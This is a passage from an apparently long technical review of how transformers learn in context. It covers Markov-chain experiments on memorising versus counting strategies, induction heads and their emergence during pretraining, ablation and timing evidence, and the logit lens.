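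Intermediate states can distinguish algorithms that produce the same final output. A model that improves its estimate layer by layer should contain partial solutions, unlike one that retrieves the answer in a single late step. But almost any gradual computation would make next-token probes more accurate in later layers, so the probe for the prepared query is more specific evidence. Even a successful probe shows only that the information is present. To show that the model uses it, researchers would have to change the partial solution and check that the prediction changes as the algorithm requires.

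The comparisons with fine-tuning in language models give good reason to reject the idea that a prompt acts like ordinary training of the whole network. They provide much less evidence about whether language models fit a small model within their activations. Direct evidence for that still comes only from transformers trained on artificial data.

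## Small transformers trained on artificial sequences

When researchers train small models on artificial sequences, they control the process that generates the data. They can therefore calculate the best prediction, which is unknown for ordinary text, and the predictions of simpler strategies, then check which of these a trained model matches. They can also change one property of the data or the training, retrain the model and see whether the mechanism changes. This lets them study, for example, why a model learns to use its context in one case and to rely on stored knowledge in another.

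### Four ways to predict a Markov chain

A Markov chain moves between a fixed set of states, and the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained small transformers on chains with ten states. Before training, they drew $K$ chains at random, each a table of 100 probabilities, one for every pair of current and next state. For each training sequence, they picked one of these chains and generated 256 states from it. The transformers had a 64-dimensional residual stream and two layers, each with one attention head and an MLP.

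A model that memorises infers which of the $K$ training chains produced a sequence, then uses that chain's probabilities, stored in its weights. A model that generalises estimates the probabilities from the sequence itself, so it can also predict chains absent from training. Either kind of model can use how often each state has occurred in the sequence, or how often each state has followed each other state. *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (2024) identified the resulting four strategies in earlier work on mixtures of Markov chains.

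The generalising strategies are add-one counting rules, like those for coins and topics. If the current state is $a$, they give the next state $b$ a probability of

$$\frac{n_b + 1}{n + 10} \;\;\text{(state counting)} \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{n_{ab} + 1}{n_a + 10} \;\;\text{(transition counting)}.$$

Here $n$ is the length of the sequence so far, $n_b$ the number of times $b$ has occurred, $n_a$ the number of earlier occurrences of $a$, and $n_{ab}$ the number of those that $b$ followed. The 10 is the number of states. The memorising strategies both compute

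$$P(b) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} P(k \mid \text{sequence})\; T_k(a \to b),$$

where $T_k(a \to b)$ is the stored probability for chain $k$. They differ in how they recognise the chain. Recognition by states compares the frequencies of single states with those typical of each chain, and recognition by transitions compares the ordered pairs.

For example, suppose there are only two states, so that the 10 becomes a 2, and two training chains. One chain stays in its current state with probability 0.9, and the other switches with probability 0.9. After "a b a b a", the four strategies give four different answers:

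| Strategy | Evidence | Probability of "b" |
|---|---|---|
| State counting | "b" was two of the five states | 3/7 = 0.43 |
| Transition counting | "b" followed "a" both times | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| Recognition by states | both chains visit "a" and "b" equally often | 0.50 |
| Recognition by transitions | four switches in a row | 0.90 |

To find out which strategy a model used, Gibson and colleagues measured the KL divergence between its output and that of each ideal predictor. Half of this measure came from sequences generated by the training chains and half from sequences generated by newly drawn chains. The new chains are necessary because transition counting and recognition give nearly the same probabilities on a long sequence from a training chain, while only counting works on a new chain.

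They varied $K$ from 8 to 1,024 and followed each model for a million training steps. At almost every point, the model's output was close to that of one of the four strategies. Models started with state counting. They then switched to recognition by states if there were few training chains, or abruptly to transition counting if there were many. A one-layer model never reached either strategy based on pairs, as one would expect if a first layer has to connect each state with its predecessor.

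### A circuit that counts and a circuit that recognises

Gibson and colleagues then traced the circuit behind each strategy. They ablated one connection at a time and kept those that mattered most. To check the result, they ablated all the others at once and compared the output with the intact model's.

Transition counting uses a statistical induction head. This is an induction circuit whose second layer spreads its attention over every position that came right after an earlier occurrence of the current state, so its output contains the share of times each state came next. In the trained models, most of this information passed through the first MLP, which the standard induction circuit doesn't need. The second MLP converts the shares into logits, which a linear map couldn't do exactly because logits are log probabilities plus a constant.

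Recognition by transitions starts in the same way, with a first attention layer that copies the previous state. The first MLP then encodes each pair of neighbouring states as a vector. The second attention layer does no matching and simply averages these vectors over the whole sequence, and the second MLP decodes the average together with the current state:

$$v = \frac{f(s_1, s_2) + f(s_2, s_3) + \dots + f(s_{n-1}, s_n)}{n-1}, \qquad \hat{p} = g(s_n, v).$$

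Here $s_1, \dots, s_n$ are the states so far, $\hat{p}$ is the prediction, and $f$ and $g$ stand for the computations of the two MLPs. The encoding has to be nonlinear, because a linear encoding, which adds one vector for the previous state to another for the next state, can't always distinguish sequences with different transitions. For example, "a a b b a" contains each of the four possible transitions once, while "a b a b a" contains only switches between "a" and "b". In both sequences, "a" and "b" each appear twice as the previous state and twice as the next state, so a linear encoding would give both the same average.

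Gibson and colleagues call the average $v$ a task vector. To test its role, they saved the output of the second attention layer while the model read a sequence from one chain, then inserted that output while the model read a sequence from another chain. The model then applied the first chain's transition probabilities to the current state of the second sequence. This is strong evidence that the model selects a stored chain through this vector. Linear readouts also suggested that the vector represents which chain is likely rather than the transition frequencies themselves, at least when there were few chains relative to the model's width.

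The connections that make up the recognition circuit are less certain than the role of the task vector. Gibson and colleagues traced the circuit in a model with 32 chains. In models with 64 and 128 chains, the same connections worked poorly on their own, and many more were needed to recover performance. Transplanting the task vector still had the expected effect.

The strategies based on single states need fewer parts of the model. The first attention layer averages the states in the sequence, and the first MLP turns the average into a prediction. To recognise a chain from this average, the model also uses the current state and the second MLP.

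### How the induction circuit gets started

The previous-state label that the first attention layer writes seems useless until the second layer can read it, and the second layer has nothing to read until the label exists. Gibson and colleagues explained how gradient descent nevertheless finds the pair by using a simplified transformer in which two numbers do almost all the work. $\delta$ is the strength of attention to the previous state, and $\beta$ is the strength of the match with the current state. Near the start, the loss is approximately

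$$L \approx L_0 - c_\delta\,\delta - c_\beta\,\beta,$$

where $L_0$ is the loss of state counting. If each half were useless alone, both coefficients would be zero.

They are slightly positive, for reasons that have little to do with the finished circuit. Averaged over random ten-state chains, the chance of being back in the same state two steps later is about 10.8% instead of 10%, so attention to the previous state helps a little by itself. Also, states that often follow the current state tend to have slightly more copies of the current state before them. Even an unfocused first layer detects this difference, so some matching is useful. Both numbers therefore grow slowly, until the softmax makes the attention selective and the loss drops suddenly.

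To test this, Gibson and colleagues randomly replaced the second-to-last state in each sequence, which removes the immediate benefit of attending to it. As the theory predicts, $\delta$ then grew with the square of training time instead of in proportion to it. The theory worked less well for designs closer to current models. Its formula for how the delay depends on sequence length held under plain gradient descent with simple position encodings, but failed with the rotary encodings that the main models used.

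### Two thresholds of data diversity

The first threshold is at about 94 training chains. Models trained on fewer chains go from state counting to recognition by states, while those trained on more form an induction circuit. Intermediate outcomes are rare. When Gibson and colleagues trained 64 models on the same 94 chains with different random starting weights, some formed the circuit early and the others never did.

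They explain this as a race between memorisation and the induction circuit. Memorising more chains takes longer, while the induction circuit takes about the same time to form however many there are. The circuit that first makes better predictions gets more weight in the output, which slows the other circuit's learning. If the output is a mixture $\vartheta p_a + (1-\vartheta)p_b$, the gradient for circuit $b$ contains the factor $1-\vartheta$, which is 0.1 when circuit $a$ has a weight of 0.9. The faster circuit can therefore stay dominant even if the slower one would have ended up with a lower loss.

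Gibson and colleagues tested this by changing the speeds. Slowing the growth of attention to the previous state roughly doubled the threshold. Speeding up memorisation, by giving the second MLP the identity of the chain, raised it about tenfold. The first change is the cleaner test because it altered only the gradient, not how the model computes predictions. Supplying the chain's identity also removes part of the task.

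A model trained on more than 94 chains can learn to predict new chains and then lose that ability, a pattern called transient generalisation. This happens because counting transitions is not the best strategy for the training data. With 128 chains, an ideal memoriser using transitions comes close to its final accuracy after about 100 states, whereas an ideal counter needs about 10,000 to match it. In sequences of 256 states, a model can therefore still lower its training loss by learning to recognise the training chains, and its predictions for new chains get worse as it does so.

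The time before this happens rises steeply with the number of chains. Gibson and colleagues fitted it with a formula that becomes infinite at about 7,000 chains. This is their estimate of a second threshold, above which generalisation is permanent. Extrapolating the share of chains that models had memorised gave an estimate of about 5,000. Both figures are extrapolations, since a model that hasn't memorised its chains yet might still do so with more training.

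Limited capacity probably causes this upper threshold. Gibson and colleagues built a smaller network with only the pair encoder, the average and the decoder. In this network, the number of chains at which memorisation lost its advantage grew roughly exponentially with the length of the task vector, as long as that length was below 100, the number of transition probabilities in a chain. Removing one hidden layer from the decoder lowered the threshold by a factor of ten, while adding one to the encoder made little difference. The difficulty therefore seems to be turning the vector back into the right probabilities. These results support the explanation for the full transformer only indirectly, because they come from the smaller network.

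The reduced network could also generalise without an induction head. When the task vector was large enough to hold all 100 transition frequencies and the training data was diverse enough, the decoder learned to read the frequencies from the vector and nearly matched transition counting. Finding a task vector in a trained model therefore doesn't prove that the model has memorised its tasks.

### Learning speed or a preference for simplicity

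The idea of a race came from an earlier study of an even simpler task. *Differential Learning Kinetics Govern the Transition from Memorization to Generalization* (Nguyen and Reddy, 2024) used $K$ random items, each with one of two labels. Every prompt contained 100 labelled items, followed by one of those items again without its label. A one-layer transformer could either memorise the labels or copy the right one from the prompt, and it switched from memorising to copying when $K$ was around 10,000.

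The MLP had enough capacity to memorise far more items than that. The time it needed to memorise grew roughly as $K^{0.7}$, while the time to learn copying grew in proportion to the prompt length $N$. If the model adopts whichever mechanism it learns faster, the threshold should be where the two times are equal, so it should grow as $N^{1/0.7} = N^{1.43}$. The measured exponent was 1.41, so doubling the prompt length raises the threshold by a factor of about 2.7. A capacity limit alone gives no reason to expect this relationship.

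Models also relied on a small statistical bias to start learning to copy. When labels are drawn at random, the majority label in the prompt is slightly more likely to be the right answer, so training pushes the attention head to attend to labels before it can find the matching item. When Nguyen and Reddy made the two labels equally common, many more models failed to learn to copy.

Transient generalisation has a somewhat different cause in this task. Copying always gives the right answer, so memorisation can't improve on it the way it can with Markov chains. In Nguyen and Reddy's experiments, copying faded only when they penalised large weights more heavily in the attention head than in the MLP. The MLP continued to memorise very slowly, until the attention weights reduced the loss by less than their penalty added. *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (Chan, Chen and colleagues,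 2025) also derives the rise and disappearance of in-context learning from a simplified model, in which a gate chooses between a predictor that uses the context and one that uses the weights.

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, instead asked which strategy a learner should prefer if it values both a good fit and simplicity. They considered one memorising predictor and one generalising predictor. After $t$ training steps, the logarithm of the odds in favour of memorising is

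$$\eta = \gamma\, t^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L \;-\; \ln 2\,\left(c_M^{\,\beta} - c_G^{\,\beta}\right).$$

$\Delta L$ is how much memorising lowers the training loss, and $c_M$ and $c_G$ are the complexities of the memorising and generalising predictors. Wurgaft and colleagues estimated complexity by compressing the code and data that each predictor needs. The memorising predictor becomes more complex with each additional task because it has to store every task. The model's output should then mix the two predictions, with weight $1/(1+e^{-\eta})$ on the memorising one.

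Suppose that $\alpha = 0.5$, $\gamma\,\Delta L = 0.1$ and the complexity term is 5. After 100 steps, $\eta = 0.1 \times 10 - 5 = -4$, and memorising has a weight of 2%. After 2,500 steps the two predictors have equal weight, and after 10,000 steps memorising has over 99%. The generalising solution has more weight at first because it is simpler, and loses weight as evidence accumulates for the solution that fits better. If the complexity term were 10, the weights would become equal after 10,000 steps instead of 2,500.

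Wurgaft and colleagues tested the formula on regression, classification and predicting which kind of ball someone will draw from an urn. In each setting they fitted only $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$, using a subset of checkpoints from 11 training runs. For regression, the predictions explained an average of 97% of the variance in the models' outputs. The formula also correctly predicted that the time before generalisation fades grows more than proportionally with the number of tasks.

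This success is impressive for a theory that doesn't use the weights, but it doesn't identify the mechanism, since several circuits could implement the same predictor. The formula also gives one mixture for each number of tasks and training steps, so it can't explain why models trained on the same 94 chains split into two groups. The race explains that split, and changing the learning speeds moved the threshold as this explanation predicts. But Wurgaft and colleagues' theory covers different kinds of tasks with one formula. It also gives wider MLPs a smaller penalty on complexity, which explains their finding that these MLPs memorise more.

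The two explanations are compatible, since a simpler solution could also be the one that gradient descent finds faster, but they have not been unified. Wurgaft and colleagues considered only two predictors and left the four strategies for Markov chains to future work. They also acknowledge that compressed file size may be a poor measure of how hard a predictor is for a transformer to implement.

### Recalling an interrupted sequence

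A single task can also require different mechanisms for successive tokens. Daniels, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall*, trained a 12-layer transformer on sequences of five-dimensional vectors, each generated by repeatedly applying a fixed matrix, as in some of the regression experiments. Each context mixed segments from several such sequences. A label at the start of each segment identified its sequence, but the labels changed from one context to the next, so the model couldn't memorise their meaning.

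When an earlier sequence resumes, only its label identifies it, so the model needs the label to predict the first resumed vector. Once that vector has appeared, the model can work out which sequence it continues and predict the next vector without the label. The model's predictions of later vectors improved early in training, but its predictions of the first resumed vector remained poor until they improved sharply after 15 to 25 million training examples, depending on the number of sequences in the context.

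To find out whether the model used the label for later vectors too, Daniels and colleagues replaced it with the label of another sequence in the context. This ruined the first prediction but had almost no effect on the later ones. In another test, they chose the sequences so that all of them would continue with the same first vector, so the model could predict the second one only from the label. It failed to do so. With two sequences, its squared error on the second vector was close to 1, about what it would get by always predicting zero, compared with about 0.01 in the normal test.

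The separation was incomplete. Late in training, when a familiar sequence contained a label that had not yet appeared in the context, the model treated the sequence partly as new, which also worsened its later predictions.

Daniels and colleagues looked for the circuits with edge pruning, a method that searches for a small set of connections sufficient for a task and removes the rest. Of the model's 32,936 connections, it kept 200 for the first vector and 40 for the second, with none in common:

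| Connections kept | Error on first vector | Error on second vector |
|---|---|---|
| All 32,936 | 0.002 | 0.004 |
| 200 for the first vector | 0.01 | 0.64 |
| 40 for the second vector | 0.32 | 0.02 |

Each circuit works fairly well on its own vector and badly on the other, which supports the idea of two mechanisms. But both have about five times the error of the full model, so the pruning removed something useful. The pruning also used only one arrangement of five sequences, in a model from an earlier training run. Since it is designed to find one small set of connections that is sufficient, the two mechanisms may still share connections in the full model.

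### A context word against a common word pair

In natural text, context often has to compete with general statistics. After "Anna gives a book to", the most common continuation is "the", but if Bob has already appeared in the text, "Bob" may be better. Nguyen and Nguyen-Tang (2025), in *One-Layer Transformers are Provably Optimal for In-context Reasoning and Distributional Association Learning*, studied an artificial version of this choice. Each sequence contains a trigger word followed by an answer word, and ends with the trigger again. The next word is a generic one, like "the", with probability $\alpha$, and otherwise the answer word from the context. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the lowest possible average loss is

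$$-0.2\ln 0.2 - 0.8\ln 0.8 = 0.50 \text{ nats}.$$

They prove that one attention layer followed by a feed-forward layer can come arbitrarily close to this minimum. This is consistent with the result of Sanford and colleagues that one-layer transformers can't solve the induction task efficiently. Here the input at each position already includes the previous word, so the attention layer only has to find the match.

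In their solution, attention raises the logit of the context word, and the feed-forward layer raises the logit of the generic word. Nguyen and Nguyen-Tang also prove that training leads to this division, but only for models whose weights have a restricted form. That form lets the feed-forward layer write only the generic word, which builds much of the division into the model.

Several models with unrestricted weights, however, reached the lowest possible loss on the training distribution but failed when the word after the trigger had never been an answer in training. The training data had only four answer words, so the models could do well without learning to copy an arbitrary word. This is another case where low training loss does not imply that a model has learned a general mechanism, even though its architecture could implement one.

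### From artificial sequences to text

The experiments on Markov chains bear on whether one mechanism could both repeat a phrase and answer "Cairo". An induction circuit takes the continuation from the context, while a recognition circuit uses the context to select knowledge stored in the weights, as abstractive tasks require. The same small architecture, trained only to predict the next token, can form either circuit, depending partly on how diverse its training data is. *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* therefore treats in-context learning as a mixture of algorithms and argues that general claims about it are unlikely to hold in every setting.

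The numerical thresholds don't carry over to language models. They depend on model size, context length and learning speed, and web text doesn't come from a countable list of chains. Web text also has no clear boundary between memorised and new tasks, as Nguyen and Reddy point out, and a large model may contain many competing circuits. In a Markov chain, the next state depends only on the current one, whereas a word can depend on words many sentences earlier. Gibson and colleagues expect longer dependencies to produce further transitions in deeper models, but they did not test this.

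Daniels and colleagues checked one of their findings on a language model. They gave checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B two examples of translation from English to Spanish, with the uninformative labels "X:" and "Y:". Accuracy on the first token of the translation rose sharply after about 50,000 training steps, while accuracy on the second token was higher and improved more gradually. When they changed the labels to "English:" and "Spanish:", the gap between the two tokens disappeared. The earlier checkpoints could therefore begin a translation, but they couldn't infer from two examples that the task was to translate.

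This matches the order in which the abilities appeared in the small model. But Daniels and colleagues measured only accuracy, so the result does not show that OLMo uses separate circuits for the two tokens. A single mechanism that improved gradually might produce a similar gap, because the first Spanish token shows which language the answer is in and so makes the second easier to predict.

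## Watching language models during pretraining

The claim that induction heads drive most in-context learning comes from Olsson and colleagues, who in 2022 followed 34 transformers through training on text. They could not multiply out the weights of models with many layers and MLPs, so they relied on indirect evidence from what changed as the models trained. They measured in-context learning by the token-loss difference, not few-shot accuracy.

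### The models and the prefix-matching score

Most of the 34 models were small, with one to six layers, and half of these had attention but no MLPs. The researchers trained each small design once on a mixture of web text, books and code, and once on books alone. Six full-scale models ranged from 13 million to 13 billion parameters, and the researchers used the remaining four to test a change to the attention mechanism. Each small model had 200 saved snapshots, while each full-scale model had only 14 or 15.

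Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads by their behaviour on a random sequence of tokens that occurs twice, so that the heads could be found without reading weights. An induction head must attend to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the logit of the token it attends to.

The prefix-matching score measures the attention half of this definition. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, give it as a formula. For $n$ random tokens followed by the same $n$ tokens again, it is

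$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=n+1}^{2n} a_{i,\,i-n+1},$$

where $a_{ij}$ is the attention weight from position $i$ to position $j$. The token at position $i$ first occurred at $i-n$, so its earlier successor is at $i-n+1$. In "pen cup foil pen cup foil", the head should attend from the fourth position to the second, from the fifth to the third and from the sixth to the fourth. If it does so with weights of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, its score is 0.8. With the usual $n = 50$, a head that spread its attention evenly would score about 0.014.

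### An abrupt change early in training

In models with more than one layer, the token-loss difference rose from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 in a short period. Olsson and colleagues place this period at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion training tokens, although they give 1 to 3 billion when describing the small models. The difference then stayed level for the rest of training.

Prefix-matching scores rose abruptly in the same period. The training loss, which otherwise fell more and more slowly, briefly fell faster, leaving a bump in the curve. One-layer models had no induction heads and no bump, and context did little to improve their predictions.

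Individual predictions also changed in the way induction heads would cause. In the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models became much better at completing "Dursleys", which occurs several times. They became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier occurrences of "Mrs". This error is more specific evidence than the timing, because a general improvement in the use of context would not be expected to cause it.

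Olsson and colleagues also checked whether the training schedule or data could have caused the change. They reduced weight decay, a penalty on large weights, only at about 5 billion tokens, after the small models had changed. The learning rate rose until 1.5 billion tokens, overlapping the start of the small models' change, but one-layer models had the same schedule and did not change. Training on books alone gave the same result. However, all models trained on a given dataset read the same text in the same order.

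Strangely, a two-layer model and a 13-billion-parameter model end up with nearly the same token-loss difference. Olsson and colleagues found that larger models gain most of their advantage within the first ten tokens of a text, and that all models then improve by a similar amount. The mechanism could still change while the difference stays constant. As the loss at position 50 falls, improving by a further 0.4 nats probably becomes harder, and new mechanisms may contribute to that improvement.

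### Smeared keys

A standard one-layer model cannot form induction heads because the key at each position contains nothing about the token before it. Olsson and colleagues removed this obstacle with smeared keys, which mix the keys of neighbouring positions:

$$\tilde{k}_j = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}.$$

Each head learns its own number $\alpha$, which the function $\sigma$ converts to a proportion between 0 and 1. Suppose "pen" follows "foil" in the text and a head has learned a proportion of 0.1. The key at "pen" is then 90% the key of "foil", so a later "foil" will match it. The head does not mix the values, so it still copies "pen".

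With smeared keys, the one-layer model showed the abrupt improvement, which it does not show without them, and the two-layer model showed it earlier than usual. This is better evidence than a coincidence in timing, because the researchers changed one thing and saw the effect they predicted. But smeared keys make it easier to use any pair of neighbouring tokens, so they could also help mechanisms other than induction. Olsson and colleagues conclude that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for the large improvement, and that bigger models may use other mechanisms as well.

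### Removing heads from small models

Ablations provided the strongest evidence. The researchers removed one head at a time from the small models, at snapshots throughout training, and measured the loss on 10,000 texts. They ran more than 50,000 ablations.

When Olsson and colleagues ablated a head for their main results, they kept the attention patterns of later heads the same as in the intact model. The ablation therefore removed the information that the head passed on, but not its influence on where later heads attended. A previous-token head can look unimportant in this test even if an induction head depends on it.

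In the attention-only models, induction heads accounted for almost all of the token-loss difference from the start of the abrupt change to the end of training. Removing most other heads increased the difference. The difference can grow even when predictions get worse. For example, if the loss rises from 3.0 to 3.3 nats at position 50 and from 2.6 to 2.8 nats at position 500, the difference grows from 0.4 to 0.5 nats. Olsson and colleagues suggest that context can contribute more when damage to a head weakens predictions from general statistics.

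Ablation results are harder to interpret in models with MLPs. An MLP might combine the outputs of two heads but work fairly well with either one, so removing one head would understate its importance. Removing a head might also disturb an MLP that made no real use of it. In the six-layer model with MLPs, ablating one induction head had the opposite of the expected effect. The researchers did not ablate heads in the full-scale models, because the computation needed to test every head grows faster than the model. They estimated that ten times as many parameters would require about 21 times as much computation.

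In a comment published with the paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported tests of the mechanism in separately trained two-layer attention-only models. He replaced the attention of a previous-token head with exact attention to the previous token, which avoided 99% of the increase in loss that ablating the head would have caused. For an induction head, attending only to exact matches, or to the first token, avoided about 65% of the increase. Allowing for matches on two tokens in a row raised this to about 75%. The simple description of an induction head is therefore a good approximation, but it leaves out about a quarter of the head's effect on the loss.

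### Heads that translate and match patterns

For large models, Olsson and colleagues looked for individual heads that met the definition of an induction head and also did something more abstract. They describe three from the model with 13 billion parameters:

| Head | Prefix-matching score | Copying score |
|---|---|---|
| Literal copying | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Translation | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| Pattern matching | 0.94 | 0.69 |

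The researchers tested the translation head on a text that gave the same sentence in English, French and German. As the model processed a later version, the head attended to the word in an earlier version whose translation came next. The head did not always raise the logit of the correct translation directly, and the researchers suspect that later layers process its output further.

The pattern-matching head received lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue cherry: 3". The number depended on whether the first word was a month or a colour and whether the second was an animal or a fruit. The head placed about 65% of its attention from the colon on the correct earlier positions, compared with about 25% if attention were spread evenly over the labels of four equally common categories.

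Olsson and colleagues explain these abilities as a fuzzy form of induction. If earlier layers give related words similar vectors, the head's usual matching operation can find a related word instead of an exact copy, and the head can promote something similar to what followed it. This is plausible, but it doesn't fully account for the answer "Cairo" after "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:". Fuzzy matching could find the earlier countries and promote capitals in general, but another component would have to supply Egypt's capital.

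The definition can also cover more than one circuit. In GPT-2, the researchers found signs of induction heads that work with positions instead of labels. An earlier head finds the previous occurrence of the current token and copies its position. The induction head then shifts this position forward by one and attends there. A high prefix-matching score therefore identifies what a head does on repeated text, but not which circuit it uses.

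Their last argument is that large and small models look alike in every measurement. If induction heads explain most in-context learning in small models, the simplest assumption is that they also do so in large ones. Against this, larger models have more heads, and other mechanisms that combine heads across layers could form at the same time and together contribute more. Olsson and colleagues graded their overall evidence as follows:

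| Claim about induction heads | Small, attention only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute to in-context learning | strong, causal | strong, causal | medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They account for most of it | strong, causal | medium, causal | medium, correlational |

The grades seem fair for the token-loss difference. Extending the conclusions to few-shot learning relies on the general correlation between the two measures and on a few hand-picked heads.

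### Predicting when induction heads form

Olsson and colleagues trained each model only once, so they could not tell how much the timing depended on chance. Aoyama and colleagues trained models of 50 to 350 million parameters with different context lengths and batch sizes, where batch size is the number of sequences the model processes before each update of its weights. They added six models from Pythia, a family of open models with many saved checkpoints, the largest with about 7 billion parameters. Across 35 models, the number of training tokens at which the prefix-matching score began its rise was approximately

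$$N = e^{13.26}\, B^{0.63}\, C^{0.38},$$

where $B$ is the batch size and $C$ the context length. The correlation between predicted and observed values was 0.986. For Pythia, with 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens per update, the formula gives about 0.8 billion tokens, or 390 updates. Doubling the batch size means that induction heads form after 55% more tokens but 23% fewer updates. Model size had no significant effect, and results from three random seeds agreed closely.

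Aoyama and colleagues also varied the repetition in the training data. They generated sequences from the word-pair statistics of web text and controlled how often a token recurred (frequency) and how often it was then followed by the same successor as before (reliability). Induction heads formed when frequency was 10% and reliability was 30%, but not when frequency was 30% and reliability was 10%. Both settings contain the same number of repeated pairs, but at 10% reliability, copying the earlier successor would be wrong nine times out of ten.

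### Abilities that appear at different times

Induction heads form predictably, but when a model first completes a particular prompt correctly varies widely. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied Pythia models with 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, with ten random seeds for each size. They counted an ability as present from the first checkpoint at which the model gave the correct next token the highest probability.

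In their copying task, the prompt contains a string followed by the same string without its last token. All ten models with 160 million parameters learned to complete it, as did all ten with 410 million, but some smaller ones never did. The time at which the ability appeared differed greatly between seeds, and larger models acquired it earlier on average. The results depended on the task:

- Most models learned early in training to complete "atten" with "tion" after the word had already appeared, including small ones.
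- Larger models learned sooner to continue a numbered list.
- Many seeds never learned to identify the indirect object in a sentence about Mary and John, even at about the size of the smallest GPT-2.

In each case, the probability of the correct token stayed low and then jumped between two neighbouring checkpoints. For most of training, Pythia's checkpoints are 1,000 updates apart, or about 2.1 billion tokens. A change that looks abrupt may therefore take nearly as long as the whole transition Olsson and colleagues described.

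To find the cause of a jump, Baherwani and colleagues compared the last checkpoint without the ability and the first one with it. They ran the later model on the prompt, saved one head's attention weights, and substituted them for the same head's attention weights in the earlier model. The earlier head then attended to the same positions as the later one, but still used its old parameters to read and pass on information. They did this for each head separately, selected the 16 that most increased the probability of the correct token, and replaced the attention weights of all 16 at once. This recovered most of the jump. In the copying task, the selected heads included one that attended to the previous token and one that attended to the token to be copied.

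This result shows that the earlier model could already use the information once its heads attended to the right places, which a coincidence in time could not show. But the researchers chose the 16 heads by their effect on the same prompt, so the result shows that some set of attention patterns is sufficient, not that each one is necessary. Different prompts for the same task also became solvable at different times. In the 410-million-parameter models, the sets of heads selected for different copying prompts overlapped by 23% on average, compared with 5% for random selection, so the prompts shared some of their mechanism but not all.

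Experiments on artificial data suggest why the timing is so variable. Baherwani and colleagues trained one-layer transformers to compute each output bit from a fixed set of earlier bits. The loss stayed level for long periods and fell suddenly whenever heads began attending to the right positions for another output. The order in which the models learned the outputs varied with the random seed. When eight of 16 input bits mattered, a model made almost no progress in 10,000 steps, but with an added bias towards the right positions it learned the task in under 1,000.

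Models with more heads learned faster, perhaps because each head searches for a useful pattern separately. This could explain why larger language models acquire abilities earlier, but the artificial task only required attention to fixed positions. An induction head has to find the right position from the text's content, and how hard that is to learn may depend on other factors.

The seed experiments are consistent with an early transition, but they make it less plausible that one event brings all in-context abilities. Olsson and colleagues averaged over thousands of tokens, so many separate abilities could appear at different times without visibly changing their curves. Aoyama and colleagues found close agreement between seeds, but they were measuring attention on random tokens. To complete a real prompt, an induction head also has to outweigh components that favour other continuations, and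 some prompts need further attention patterns. A model can therefore form induction heads at the usual time but learn to solve a given prompt much later or not at all.

### What timing can and cannot prove

The order of events can rule out some explanations. If a model made good use of its context before it had any induction heads, those heads could not be the cause. When two changes seem simultaneous, the conclusion depends on how often the researchers saved snapshots of the model. Olsson and colleagues saved snapshots of their full-scale models only each time the number of updates doubled. For most of these models, that means consecutive snapshots at 2.15 billion, about 4.3 billion and about 8.6 billion tokens. Changes a billion tokens apart could easily appear to coincide.

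Even with perfect resolution, two things may emerge together because they have a common cause. Olsson and colleagues suggest that the transition might be the point at which a model learns to combine heads across layers, which would make induction heads and other mechanisms possible at the same time. The training data could also be a common cause, since text with reliable repetitions favours both induction heads and any other mechanism that uses earlier text to predict later tokens. To separate these possibilities, researchers have to change one mechanism and see whether the ability changes too, as they did with ablations in small models.

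Even if induction heads and in-context learning emerge together, this doesn't show that induction heads remain solely responsible for it later in training. In Pythia, Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads appeared at around update 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads only at around 16,000. Few-shot accuracy began to rise with the induction heads but continued to improve after their scores had levelled off. Based on timing alone, induction heads could explain the start of this improvement but hardly all of it. Yin and Steinhardt's ablations suggest that function-vector heads matter more for few-shot accuracy.

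Small artificial tasks let researchers test causes directly during training. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) describes a simplified transformer whose behaviour depends on 19 numbers. Together, the three that grew largest form an induction head, and the loss fell as they grew. The head still emerged, slightly faster, when the other 16 could not contribute. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues held chosen activations fixed throughout training on artificial data. They identified three smaller circuits that interact to produce the induction head and the sudden drop in loss.

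These experiments leave little doubt about what causes the drop in their own tasks, where a model succeeds by finding an earlier item and copying its label. But many mechanisms can help predict ordinary text at once. Şahin and colleagues later ran a comparable test on text by discouraging copying during training and checking which in-context abilities still developed.

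## Following a prediction through the layers of a trained model

Studies of pretraining can show when an ability appears. To explain how a trained model arrives at a particular next token, researchers follow single predictions from the first layer to the last. This is possible because the residual stream has the same number of dimensions after every layer, so the unembedding matrix can turn any intermediate state into scores for tokens.

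### The logit lens

A blogger who writes as nostalgebraist introduced this method in 2020 and called it the logit lens. It applies the model's final normalisation and unembedding to the state $h_\ell$ after layer $\ell$:

$$p^{(\ell)} = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\mathrm{Norm}(h_\ell)\,W_U\big).$$

*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes a browser tool that displays these readings for people without a research background. In one example, the state at "Tower" in a prompt about the Eiffel Tower ranks "France" first and "Paris" third after layer 20. At a workshop that Lincroft and colleagues ran using Llama-3.1-8B, a model from 2024, a philosophy student entered the few-shot prompt "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:". Several intermediate layers ranked "steward" highly, but the final layer predicted "co", presumably the start of "copilot".

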